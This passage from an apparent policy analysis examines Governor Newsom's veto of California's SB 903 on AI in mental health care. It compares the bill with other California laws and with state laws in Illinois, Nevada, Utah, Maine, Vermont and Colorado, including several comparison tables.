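The enrolled text on GovBuddy retains a statement of purpose from the early versions, "ensuring these services are delivered by licensed professionals," although the rule that would have done so most directly had been removed in June.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom had SB 903 for three weeks and vetoed it on his last day to act. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, describes his reasons and links to the official veto message. According to Bihorac, Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening determinations, and invited further work on preserving professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements. Bihorac only paraphrases the message, so Newsom's exact reasons remain unconfirmed.

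If the paraphrase is accurate, the complaint that the bill was too broad applies better to its rules for clinics than to its rules for consumer products. The advertising ban covered one kind of chatbot and one kind of claim, and the bill left people free to discuss their problems with ChatGPT. For clinics, it restricted any artificial intelligence used in connection with diagnosing or treating a mental health disorder, including software that suggests antidepressant doses. Clinics could have kept using such software only with a professional's approval.

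The objection about screening is consistent with the August exemption for questionnaires if "determinations" means decisions about what care a patient needs. The exemption would have let AI ask the questions, add up the score and send it on without anyone's approval, but it did not cover using the score to decide anything.

The enrolled text also had a problem with screening done outside mental health clinics, often by family doctors. The bill's list of 18 kinds of licensed professional includes physicians only if they devote a substantial portion of their time to psychiatry, or the patient reasonably believes they do. Most family doctors and pediatricians do not spend that much of their time on psychiatry.

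If a family practice used AI to pick out patients who should see a therapist based on their depression questionnaires, the bill would have required a licensed professional to approve each decision. The patient's own doctor usually would not have qualified, so the practice would have had to find a psychiatrist, a therapist or someone else on the bill's list.

Even the questionnaire exemption might not have helped this practice, because it covered sending the score "to a licensed professional for review," which, read literally, did not include a family doctor. A licensing board might have overlooked this, and simple scoring software might not have counted as artificial intelligence. A doctor who read the answers and decided without AI would have faced no risk. But the wording supports the complaint that the bill went too far on routine screening, and legislators could have fixed it by also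 letting practices send the score to the patient's treating physician.

Newsom's invitation is harder to assess because Bihorac does not say which requirements Newsom would have accepted. On the day of the veto, Newsom also signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to a licensed clinician. Bihorac reads the two decisions together but does not report that Newsom gave AB 1979 as a reason in his veto message.

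Bihorac also reports no objection from Newsom to the advertising ban, the consent rule or the cost to the licensing boards. The summary is short and could easily have left out an objection, so it doesn't show that he approved of the rest of the bill.

On the day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom signed another AI bill that opponents had called too broad, SB 947, on employers' use of automated decisions. The California Chamber of Commerce said that SB 947 had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards," according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

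That day he also vetoed AB 2575, a bill to protect clinicians who override AI recommendations. Nonalgorithmic reports that he objected to that bill for a different reason: it would have made the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards outside that office's expertise. SB 903 was less open to this criticism because it gave such questions mainly to the licensing boards, which already judge clinicians' work.

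### The 2025 veto of AB 1064

Newsom had also objected to the breadth of an earlier chatbot bill, which he vetoed on October 13, 2025. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

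Newsom wrote that he strongly supported the goal but that the bill imposed "such broad restrictions" that it might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of these products (AP, *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*). He added that the state could not prepare young people for a future full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether" (Los Angeles Times, *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit*, 2025).

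Newsom's argument against AB 1064 was about how companies would respond. Because no developer can guarantee what a language model will say, a cautious company might have withdrawn its product from everyone under 18, even though the bill did not ban chatbots for minors outright. A similar argument applies to SB 903. A clinic that could not find enough professionals to approve AI screening results might have stopped using the screening, although the bill did not ban it. Bihorac's summary does not say whether Newsom made that argument about SB 903.

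The likely consequences differ, though. AB 1064 might have cut teenagers off from a chatbot altogether, whereas under SB 903 a person would still have screened patients whose clinic switched off its screening tool, perhaps after a longer wait. The bill had also been changed substantially to meet its critics' objections by the time it reached Newsom. Bauer-Kahan, whose own bill Newsom had vetoed nine months earlier, chaired the committee that replaced several of SB 903's bans with an approval requirement.

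TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed both bills. It ran social media ads urging the public to ask for a veto of AB 1064, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is evidence of lobbying, but it does not show that lobbying decided either case.

On the day he vetoed AB 1064, Newsom signed SB 243, Padilla's bill on companion chatbots, which Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* describes as the narrower of the two. According to Axios, he also promised to develop a bill on children's AI safety the next year that would build on Padilla's law. On September 10, 2026, he signed SB 1119, which fits that description. Vetoing AB 1064 as too broad therefore led to a new law within 11 months. Newsom was still in office to negotiate and sign that law, but he will not be in office for a successor to SB 903.

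### Responses to the veto

Padilla and the bill's four sponsors do not appear to have published a response to the veto. Their statements in the August 31 press release came a month before the veto and do not address Newsom's objections.

Union leaders commented on Newsom's AI decisions as a whole. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills on their priority list and lost two that would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the new laws but said that unions still wanted rules for AI in health care and "human oversight of these technologies." Such oversight was also the main aim of SB 903, but Gonzalez was responding to the results for the whole list, not to this veto in particular.

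In the most direct commentary, Bihorac argues that California has strengthened the principle that professional judgment belongs to the clinician, but hasn't settled what happens when a clinician has to resist a system that the employer has bought and wants everyone to use. SB 903 would have helped only partly with that. It would have protected therapists from discipline by a licensing board when a tool their employer required broke the rules, but not from punishment by the employer for refusing to use the tool. AB 2575 addressed retaliation, and Newsom vetoed that as well.

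### Why there was no override

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 903 had passed with 40 votes in the Senate and 74 in the Assembly, so an override would have succeeded if every member had voted the same way again.

Large majorities for a bill are a poor guide to whether the Legislature will override a veto. It has not overridden a governor since 1979, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press, although vetoes are common. Newsom vetoed nearly 16 percent of the roughly 1,200 bills that legislators passed in 2024, CalMatters reports. Legislators risk very little by voting for a popular bill, but voting to override means publicly defeating the governor. In 2026, he belonged to the same party as most members and still had other bills to decide on until the end of September.

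An override was even less likely because legislators would have had to return to Sacramento from their final recess to vote on it. The end of the session made an override impossible, because the new Legislature cannot revive a bill from the old one.

In early December, the bill's official history still listed the veto as "pending," the standard entry after a veto. The California State Senate prints vetoed bills in its agenda with the number of votes needed for an override, as in *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), whether or not anyone plans to call a vote.

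Vetoes like this one usually stand, as happened with SB 388, another of Padilla's bills. According to the bill-tracking site Legiplex, Newsom vetoed SB 388 on October 13, 2025, and the veto remained pending until March 2, 2026, when the Senate listed it as sustained and struck the bill from its file. The veto stayed pending that long because days in joint recess do not count toward the 60-day limit on considering a veto. SB 388 had received 32 votes in its last Senate vote, also more than the 27 needed to override a veto.

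### Prospects for a new bill

As of December 5, 2026, neither Padilla nor the sponsors appear to have announced a successor to SB 903. The new session opens on December 7, so a bill could follow within days. It would have to start over, with a new number and new votes in every committee.

Newsom will not decide on a new bill, because he leaves office in early January and legislators normally have to wait about a month after a bill's introduction before acting on it. His successor could sign a bill identical to SB 903 or veto a narrower one. If a new bill followed SB 903's timetable, it would reach the new governor in September 2027 and, if signed, take effect in January 2028. The session lasts two years, so the bill could also take until 2028 to pass.

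The advertising ban would probably be the easiest part to pass again. Opponents focused on other rules, and a bill with only the ban would avoid the dispute over screening. But it would leave out the limits on clinics' software that the health workers' union wanted most.

A new bill that kept the review requirement would need to handle screening better. Letting any treating physician approve the results would solve the family doctor's problem without removing human review. Legislators could go further and let AI make low-risk decisions, such as offering an earlier appointment, before a professional checks them within a fixed time. That would shorten the wait for approval, but a patient whom the software wrongly judged safe might go without help until the check. The sponsors wanted a professional to catch that kind of mistake beforehand.

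## California laws that apply without SB 903

California already regulates some of what SB 903 would have covered, through separate laws on companion chatbots, on AI that poses as a licensed clinician, and on AI in clinics. Newsom signed two of these laws, SB 1119 and AB 1979, the same month he vetoed SB 903.

| Law | Who must comply | Main requirement | Who can enforce it | In effect from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
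| AB 3030 (2024) | Health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices, group practices | Label clinical messages written by generative AI | State health department and medical boards | January 1, 2025 |
| SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI and have a suicide protocol | People injured by a violation, in court | January 1, 2026 |
| AB 489 (2025) | Developers and deployers of AI | Do not imply that a licensed professional is giving the AI's advice | Health licensing boards | January 1, 2026 |
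| SB 1119 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Protect minors and undergo child safety audits | Harmed children and their parents, in court, among others | January 1, 2027, by default |
| AB 1979 (2026) | The same organizations as AB 3030, and companies that offer health care chatbots | Leave licensed work to licensed people, and keep chatbot users' health information confidential | Licensing boards, and anyone who can enforce the medical privacy act | January 1, 2027 |

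The effective date for SB 1119 is the usual one for a law signed in 2026, but a bill can set later dates for particular duties, such as audits.

### Labels on messages that AI writes

AB 3030 applies when a clinic uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Inside Privacy's *California enacts health AI bill and protections for neural data* explains that the message must include clear instructions for reaching a human and a disclaimer that AI generated it. In a continuing online chat, the disclaimer has to stay on the screen throughout. Messages about appointments and bills don't need one.

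A clinic can omit AB 3030's AI disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. SB 903 would have required a professional to approve what AI told patients in therapy, so a clinic that complied by having one read every message could have dropped the disclaimer. Patients might then never have learned that AI wrote the messages, because SB 903's own notice rule covered only recording and transcribing.

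AB 3030 probably does not apply to most therapists in private practice, because a solo therapist does not run a physician's office and the law defines a group practice as one made up of physicians. The Medical Board of California enforces the law for doctors, according to information on its website (2026).

### Companion chatbots and AI that claims a license

SB 243 requires the operator of a companion chatbot to say clearly that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. The operator must also have a protocol, published online, for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to a crisis service if they express thoughts of either. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break. From July 2027,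 operators must report their number of crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.

These provisions don't stop a companion chatbot from offering therapy. SB 243 covers what the chatbot does in a crisis, regardless of how its maker labels it.

California's licensing acts already reserved titles such as "psychologist" for license holders, and AB 489 lets the state's licensing boards enforce those restrictions against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bans wording that implies a licensed person is providing the AI's care or advice. According to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*, this covers misleading titles, letters after a name, and phrases that suggest clinical authority. The ban applies to wording in the product as well as in its advertising, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

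The California Medical Association supported AB 489 but later opposed SB 903 unless legislators amended it. The two positions are consistent because AB 489 restricts companies that pretend to have clinicians, while SB 903 would also have restricted the tools that real clinicians use.

SB 1119 protects minors who use companion chatbots, partly through independent child safety audits. It also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, except for certain FDA-regulated products. This requirement is stronger than SB 903's advertising ban, which applied only to claims about a chatbot. A company that never used the word "therapy" would have complied with the ban but could still violate SB 1119 if it let its chatbot diagnose a 14-year-old with depression.

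Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, and so can a parent on the child's behalf. The other 2026 bills that WilmerHale reviewed created no such right and left enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General. Adults have no equivalent protection against a chatbot that tries to treat them.

### AB 1979 and AI in clinics

AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, comes closest to replacing SB 903's rules for clinics, though it covers health care in general. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and the Medical Board of California was neutral. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported it outright but had wanted amendments to SB 903. AB 1979 met more opposition in the Assembly, which approved its final version 66–10 on August 27 and passed SB 903 74–1 three days later.

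Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed providers can still use their own professional judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for someone with a license, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The rule about unlicensed staff keeps a clinic from getting around the ban by having software tell a receptionist what to ask a suicidal patient and what to conclude from the answers.

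(GovBuddy's summary above the text also credits AB 1979 with the disclaimer on AI-written messages, but that rule comes from AB 3030.)

AB 1979 does not define "independently," so it is unclear how much human involvement is enough. A clinic might argue that its software does not act independently if a psychologist looks over a list of its decisions every evening. SB 903 would have required a licensed professional to review and approve those decisions.

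AB 1979 does not list the functions that require a license. A board has to find them in the licensing acts, most of which legislators wrote with human practitioners in mind. SB 903 named the acts it restricted, such as triage and detecting emotions, which made it clearer than AB 1979 but also broader. Under AB 1979, a clinic whose software labels patients' moods could argue that noticing someone's mood doesn't require a license.

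Software for documentation and communication is exempt if it does not apply professional judgment. Examples include reminders, notices of updates to a health record, and help finding information a patient has asked for.

Enforcement of AB 1979 is limited. The Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board handles violations by physicians. Other boards keep their existing powers, but under AB 1979 they can seek a court order only to the extent that the violation amounts to unlicensed practice of a health profession. A hospital that pressed its therapists to follow the software's advice could violate the rule on professional judgment without engaging in unlicensed practice, and AB 1979 does not name an agency to act against the hospital. SB 903 had a similar problem with large employers.

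The clinical rules also leave out some people and companies that SB 903 would have covered. They use AB 3030's definitions, so they probably do not apply to a solo therapist. Nor do they cover a company that sells a therapy chatbot directly to the public, unless it runs a clinic or medical practice. SB 903's review requirement would have applied to any "individual, corporation, or entity."

### Privacy for people who use health chatbots

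The other half of AB 1979 does apply to chatbot companies. It extends the state's medical privacy act to "health care chatbots," meaning products that use generative AI to give adaptive, human-like responses, are marketed by their makers as facilitating or supporting health services, and use a consumer's health information for that purpose. The company must protect users' medical information as a health care provider would, and faces the same penalties if it doesn't. It counts as a provider only under the privacy act, so AB 1979 does not allow it to practice as one.

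The act already covered some mental health apps, but only for information about a diagnosed or inferred disorder. The new category covers anything related to physical or mental health "or wellness" that the user reveals or the chatbot infers. If someone tells a health care chatbot that they have been sleeping badly since a divorce, that information could now be protected even without a diagnosed or inferred disorder.

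The new privacy rules probably protect chatbot users more than SB 903 would have, since its clause on selling therapy data prohibited only what was already illegal. But whether the rules apply depends on how a company markets its chatbot. The veto removes the incentive that SB 903's advertising ban would have given companies to drop the word "therapist." A company that dropped it might have claimed to be outside the privacy rules too.

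### Other laws on AI in patient care

Apart from AB 1979, the main law signed in September 2026 that limits AI in patient care is SB 503, which deals with bias. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists only these two measures under its heading on doctors making the final call. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* includes a third law, but it covers customers' access to human service agents and exempts some hospital communications.

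SB 503 requires developers and health care organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify clinical AI systems that could give people worse care because of a protected characteristic such as race, and to reduce that risk. For example, a clinic would have to address triage software that underestimates the symptoms of patients from one ethnic group. SB 903 had no rule on bias. A professional who approved the software's recommendations one at a time could easily miss a pattern that appears only across hundreds of patients.

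Developers must also tell the clinic what kinds of data they used to train the system, how they tested it and what its known risks are. Reed Smith expects clinics to welcome this information because developers are generally unwilling to provide it. The disclosure may not satisfy the health workers' union that called Kaiser's screening tool a "black box," since developers give it to the organization using the tool and not to that organization's therapists or patients.

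SB 1120, which Newsom signed together with AB 3030 in 2024, applies to health plans and insurers. Pluribus News' *Calif. sets guardrails for AI in health care* describes it as limiting AI in coverage decisions. Under the law, only a physician or another qualified clinician may decide that care is not medically necessary, so a plan cannot let software refuse to pay for a patient's therapy on that ground. SB 1120 would not normally apply to a clinic that puts the same patient at the bottom of a waiting list, because that is not a coverage decision.

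SB 947, the new law on automated employment decisions, protects therapists as employees. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and if the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A clinic whose software rates therapists' sessions could not fire a therapist based on the rating alone.

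Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override AI from retaliation. It would also have limited a defense that blames the clinician for not overriding a faulty AI recommendation. His veto message did not discuss the limit on that defense, according to Nonalgorithmic. Therapists in California now have a legal right to use their own judgment, at least in the organizations that AB 1979 covers, but a defendant can still try to blame them for relying on a faulty AI recommendation.

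### Four situations with and without SB 903

The table compares the law as it will stand on January 1, 2027, when SB 903 would also have taken effect.

| Situation | Law without SB 903 | What SB 903 would have added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot calls itself a licensed therapist | AB 489 prohibits it | Almost nothing |
| A company advertises "AI therapy" without claiming a license | No clear ban, though older licensing laws might apply | A clear ban, if the product is a companion chatbot |
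| A clinic lets AI decide who needs an urgent appointment | AB 1979 prohibits it if the decision legally requires a license | A licensed professional would have to approve the AI's decision |
| A therapist records sessions with an AI scribe | Everyone in the session must consent to the recording | The patient must also be told about the AI and its purpose, and consent must be explicit and documented |

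AB 489 already lets the licensing boards seek a court order when a chatbot claims to be a licensed therapist. The law now forbids claims like the one Sewell Setzer's chatbot allegedly made, that it had been licensed since 1999. Naming a character "Psychologist" probably violates it too. SB 903 would have given the boards the same power, but only against companion chatbots. It would have helped mainly if a company could persuade a court that its disclaimers kept anyone from thinking a licensed person was involved.

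SB 903 would have changed the law most clearly on advertising "AI therapy." AB 489 is a poor fit for such ads because a company that openly says AI provides the therapy is not implying that a licensed person does. The boards could try older laws. The law against unlicensed medical practice covers anyone who "advertises or holds themselves out as practicing" a way of treating the sick, according to a summary by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. Another law bans advertising professional clinical counseling without a license. But a board would first have to convince a court that selling software amounts to practicing or offering these professions.

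A licensed therapist who offers a chatbot may not make misleading public statements to attract business, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. State consumer law also prohibits deceptive advertising by anyone. Neither rule prohibits truthful advertising, but SB 903 would have banned advertising a companion chatbot as "AI therapy" even if the chatbot worked. Senate staff's claim that mental health chatbots operate in a "legal gray area" is therefore much more convincing for this kind of advertising than for chatbots that claim to be licensed.

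The clinic's appointments are the hardest case. AB 1979 defines clinical decision support to include AI that helps with decisions on the "timing of care," so a tool that ranks patients by urgency fits, and any clinician involved must be free to disagree with it. If no clinician is involved, it matters whether the law requires a license to decide who can wait. A receptionist doesn't need one to give out appointments in the order people call, but concluding from someone's symptoms that they can safely wait three weeks looks much more like a clinical assessment, and a board could reasonably say that AI may not do it alone.

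The exemption for scheduling software applies only if the scheduling "does not require a professional license," and whether triage requires one is disputed. SB 903 would have resolved this by explicitly requiring a professional to approve triage decisions. It would also have covered telehealth companies that do not count as clinics. But professionals would have had to approve even routine screening decisions, a requirement to which Newsom reportedly objected. Existing law addresses the most dangerous case, in which nobody qualified is involved, but it does not tell clinics how much involvement is enough.

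The main protection for patients whose therapists use AI scribes is the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which predates these tools. The act makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation, such as a therapy session, without the consent of everyone in it. According to WilmerHale, SB 690, a 2026 law, ended private lawsuits under the act's rules on devices that log the source and destination of communications. Those rules are separate from the ones on recording conversations.

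A therapist who secretly used an AI scribe would therefore already be breaking the law, and the patient could sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their losses, whichever is greater. SB 903 gave patients no express right to sue, so its consent rule would have been weaker in that respect. AB 3030 does not require a label on the scribe's notes, because they are not messages to the patient. AB 1979's exemption for documentation should cover a plain transcript, but perhaps not a draft that suggests a diagnosis.

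SB 903 would have required therapists to explain the AI tool's purpose and get the patient's clear consent. Under the recording law, a patient who knows about the recording and keeps talking may have consented by implication, and the therapist does not have to mention AI. A patient who agrees to be recorded might expect the therapist to listen to the recording and not realize that a software company will turn it into a medical record. SB 903 also named transcription separately, which would have helped with scribes that turn speech into text without keeping audio, since a company could argue that these do not "record" anything.

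## How other states and the federal government regulate AI therapy

SB 903 began as a close copy of an Illinois law, but legislators amended it until the two differed on most substantive points. Illinois and Nevada prohibit companies from offering AI therapy, while Utah allows it under certain conditions. Some states that acted in 2026 followed Illinois, and others mainly restrict what companies claim about their chatbots or how therapists use them.

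### What California copied from Illinois and what it changed

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) took effect on August 1, 2025, and SB 903 would have created a California chapter with the same title. The bill also copied most of the Illinois act's purpose clause, its definitions of peer support and religious counseling, and its rule that closing something on a screen is not consent. The table compares the rest of the Illinois text with the enrolled text of SB 903.

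| Subject | Illinois | SB 903 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offering therapy to the public | Only licensed professionals may conduct it | Nobody may advertise a companion chatbot as therapy |
| What counts as therapy | Services to diagnose, treat "or improve" mental or behavioral health | Services to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder |
| AI that talks with patients in therapy | Banned | Allowed with a professional's approval, or with FDA clearance |
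| AI that detects emotions | Banned | Allowed with approval |
| AI triage | Not mentioned | Allowed with approval |
| Consent to AI recording | Written | Spoken or written |
| Exemptions | Religious counseling, peer support, self-help materials | The same, plus training and some research |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | No fine of its own |

The most important difference is in the first row. Illinois prohibits a company from letting a chatbot treat people, whatever the company calls the product, while under SB 903's advertising ban it could often have complied by calling the product something else.

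The words "or improve" also make the Illinois law much broader because, taken literally, they cover an app that helps people worry less. The exemption for self-help materials might cover such an app, but Illinois, like California, did not say whether a chatbot counts as "materials." The text published by the Illinois General Assembly lists reassurance and empathy as examples of therapeutic communication, so a clinic's chatbot could break the rules by replying kindly to an upset patient. California dropped those examples.

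Illinois excludes physicians from its list of licensed professionals, so its limits on how professionals use AI don't apply to psychiatrists, who come first on SB 903's list. Taken literally, the exclusion would also stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which legislators almost certainly did not intend. Illinois also has no research exemption, so a university that wanted to repeat the Therabot trial there would have to argue that a study does not offer therapy "to the public."

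Some of California's changes made the rules stricter. SB 903 added triage, and it would have applied its limits to companies as well as professionals and made employers responsible for the tools they chose. In Illinois, the professional keeps "full responsibility" for everything the AI produces, with no exception for tools the employer required.

Enforcement is simpler in Illinois. One agency, the Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, can investigate anyone, licensed or not, and impose the fine after a hearing. California would have divided enforcement among several boards.

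### Nevada's ban

Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, signed AB 406 on June 5, 2025, and it took effect on July 1, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not state or imply that their systems can provide such care, or call any feature or avatar a therapist, counselor or psychiatrist. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000.

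The words "specifically programmed" probably exclude ChatGPT, and perhaps also a companion chatbot that starts treating someone. The rule on claims applies to any AI system and covers what the system says about itself, but only if the company "knowingly" caused or programmed it to make the claim. A company whose chatbot falsely claimed to have a therapist's license could argue that it did not know, though each complaint it received would weaken that defense.

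Nevada's AB 406 is stricter with therapists than Illinois's law or SB 903. Therapists in Nevada may use AI only for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organizing session notes, and a professional's approval does not permit other uses. A therapist probably may not have AI draft a treatment plan, even if the therapist then corrects it. Therapists must also check the accuracy of AI-generated notes themselves, which SB 903 did not expressly require. AB 406 does not require the patient's consent to those notes.

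Nevada prohibits many uses of AI that SB 903 would have allowed with consent or approval. That makes it hard to accept the claim in Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) that SB 903 would be the most restrictive law on AI in mental health if it passed. Manatt based the claim on the bill's requirement that therapists and clinics get consent before AI recorded therapy or triage.

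Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists or social workers. But the state's Department of Education must write a policy on how those employees may use AI while counseling pupils. The policy can permit uses that the law denies to other clinicians, such as psychologists in private practice.

Nevada also has to publish advice for people who use AI when they are struggling, including when to see a professional instead and where to find free or cheap help in a crisis. SB 903 had no similar requirement. Since Nevada's ban leaves general-purpose chatbots available, the advice may reach more people than the ban affects.

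The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favors limited government, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the law, AB 406, could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The Therabot trial partly supports this, but only for closely supervised chatbots. A better criticism is that AB 406 gives developers no way to prove that a good product works, because it has no exception for research or for chatbots that the FDA clears.

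### Utah's conditions

Utah passed its law before either ban. HB 452, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), took effect on May 7, 2025. It lets companies offer mental health chatbots and regulates the chatbots much like other consumer products.

The law covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold the kind of conversation a person would have with a therapist. It applies only if the supplier claims that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. Because of the reasonable-person test, a company could not necessarily avoid the law by renaming its "AI therapist" a "wellness companion." The law exempts chatbots that only deliver scripted exercises or only match people with human therapists.

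A covered chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, again if the person returns after more than a week, and whenever the person asks. The supplier may not sell or share users' health information or what they type. The main exceptions are for a user's own doctor or health plan and for contractors that keep the chatbot working.

Suppliers also may not use what someone types to choose or tailor advertisements, so they cannot show a user a mattress ad because the user mentioned insomnia. The chatbot may promote a product only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any business connection. It may still recommend a licensed therapist. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

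These privacy rules are stronger than SB 903's clause on therapy data, which would have prohibited only what was already illegal. However, they do not expressly prohibit a supplier from training its own models on users' conversations.

The most unusual part of HB 452 is a defense for suppliers accused of unlicensed or unprofessional practice. To use it, a supplier must have filed a written safety policy with the state, followed it, and kept records of the models and training data it used. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in developing the chatbot, how the supplier responds in real time when someone is in danger, and how the supplier puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

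The supplier must also test that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is demanding if taken seriously. Every model did worse than the therapists in the crisis tests by Moore's team. Those models are old, but a supplier with similar results would struggle to claim equal risk. But the law does not specify a test, and the state does not have to approve the policy when the supplier files it. Nobody outside the company might look closely at the results until there is a case against it.

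In March 2026 Utah reached an agreement with an AI psychiatry company under a program that offers temporary relief from some state laws, according to Manatt Health. In April the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of a pilot under a similar agreement, which lets AI renew prescriptions. The board complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. State officials refused to suspend the pilot, noting that a physician still reviewed every renewal, but promised to consult the board about future health care agreements.

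### The laws of 2026

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Missouri may be a sixth. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (Engine, 2026) reports that Missouri's legislature sent the governor a bill that included a ban on AI therapy chatbots.

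Regulating AI therapy does not divide the parties much. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026, with a similar pattern in laws on AI and mental health.

Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont follow the Illinois approach of reserving therapy for professionals. Maine's governor signed its law on April 13 (Maine Legislature, *LD 2082*, 2026). The law prohibits offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides the service, and a violation may count as an unfair trade practice. The law firm Orrick notes an exception for approved research and for AI that the federal health department has authorized. The FDA is part of that department, so an FDA-authorized chatbot could presumably qualify.

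Maine requires therapists to disclose more about AI recording than SB 903 would have. Before an AI scribe records or transcribes a session, the therapist must explain in writing how the data will be stored, whether anyone will use it for training, and how it will be deleted when treatment ends. Of these three disclosures, SB 903 would have required at most the one about training.

Rhode Island also bars professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or treatment plans. Becker's Behavioral Health gives January 1, 2027 as the law's effective date, while Manatt Health gives June 22, 2026. Becker's may have confused this law with a separate Rhode Island chatbot law that takes effect in January.

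Vermont's law took effect on June 17. As introduced, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) would have barred professionals from using AI to interact with clients or detect their emotions. The final law is looser, much like SB 903. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with HIPAA if they stay within their scope of practice and review and approve the services. Vermont kept a rule for companies that is closer to Illinois's. Companies may not provide or advertise mental health services, with or without AI, unless a professional provides the services or the services are part of an approved study, according to Digital Health Insights.

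Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, which took effect on August 12, is the law most similar to SB 903's final text. It limits how therapists use AI and restricts what anyone may claim about an AI system. It does not prohibit AI therapy chatbots, although Becker's says it does.

Colorado settled several questions that SB 903 left open. AI may talk with clients in therapy only if the therapist is taking part at the same time. A therapist could use a chatbot as a third participant in a session, but could not send a patient home with one and review the conversations later. The kind of supervision used for Therabot would not comply outside a research study.

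The law also exempts journaling, mood tracking, therapeutic homework and many similar tools, as long as they do not diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are not a substitute for clinical care. Opponents of SB 903 had asked for a similar exemption.

Colorado's exemption for FDA-authorized products is much less useful. It applies only if the product "does not diagnose or treat mental health disorders," but diagnosing or treating them is usually the reason for seeking FDA authorization. According to Manatt Health, Colorado has separately prohibited public and private health plans from paying for psychotherapy that an AI system performs.

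Therapists must get written consent for recording once, and again only if the purpose or manner of use changes materially. They may not deny therapy to a client who refuses. This protection is stronger than the one in SB 903, which covered only a patient's existing "rights to care."

The advertising rule covers any AI system, not only companion chatbots, and applies to the system's interface and replies as well as its advertisements. A company may not claim that its AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist, or suggest that users' data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. SB 903 did not prohibit the confidentiality claim, although people may tell a chatbot much more if they believe it.

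Tennessee's law, which is less than a page long, regulates only how AI systems are described. It bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from representing that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional." LexBlog (2026) reports that the law took effect on July 1 and lets private parties sue, which SB 903 did not expressly do. But it is narrower than SB 903 in what it prohibits, because a company that advertises "AI therapy" might argue that it never called its software a professional.

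Nebraska included a similar rule in a broader chatbot law. According to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, the law bars conversational AI services from representing themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care. Manatt Health lists similar provisions in new chatbot laws from Colorado, Georgia and Idaho.

The table shows how the main laws differ on three practical questions. "Not addressed" means the listed law has no rule on that question, though a state's ordinary licensing laws might.

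| Law | Can a company offer a therapy chatbot to the public? | Can it call the chatbot a therapist? | Can a therapist let AI talk with patients in treatment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | No | No | No |
| Nevada | No, if programmed for therapy | No | No |
| Maine | No, with exceptions for research and federally authorized AI | No | No, with the same exceptions |
| Vermont | No, except in an approved study | No | Yes, with review and approval |
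| Colorado | Not addressed | No | Only if the therapist takes part live |
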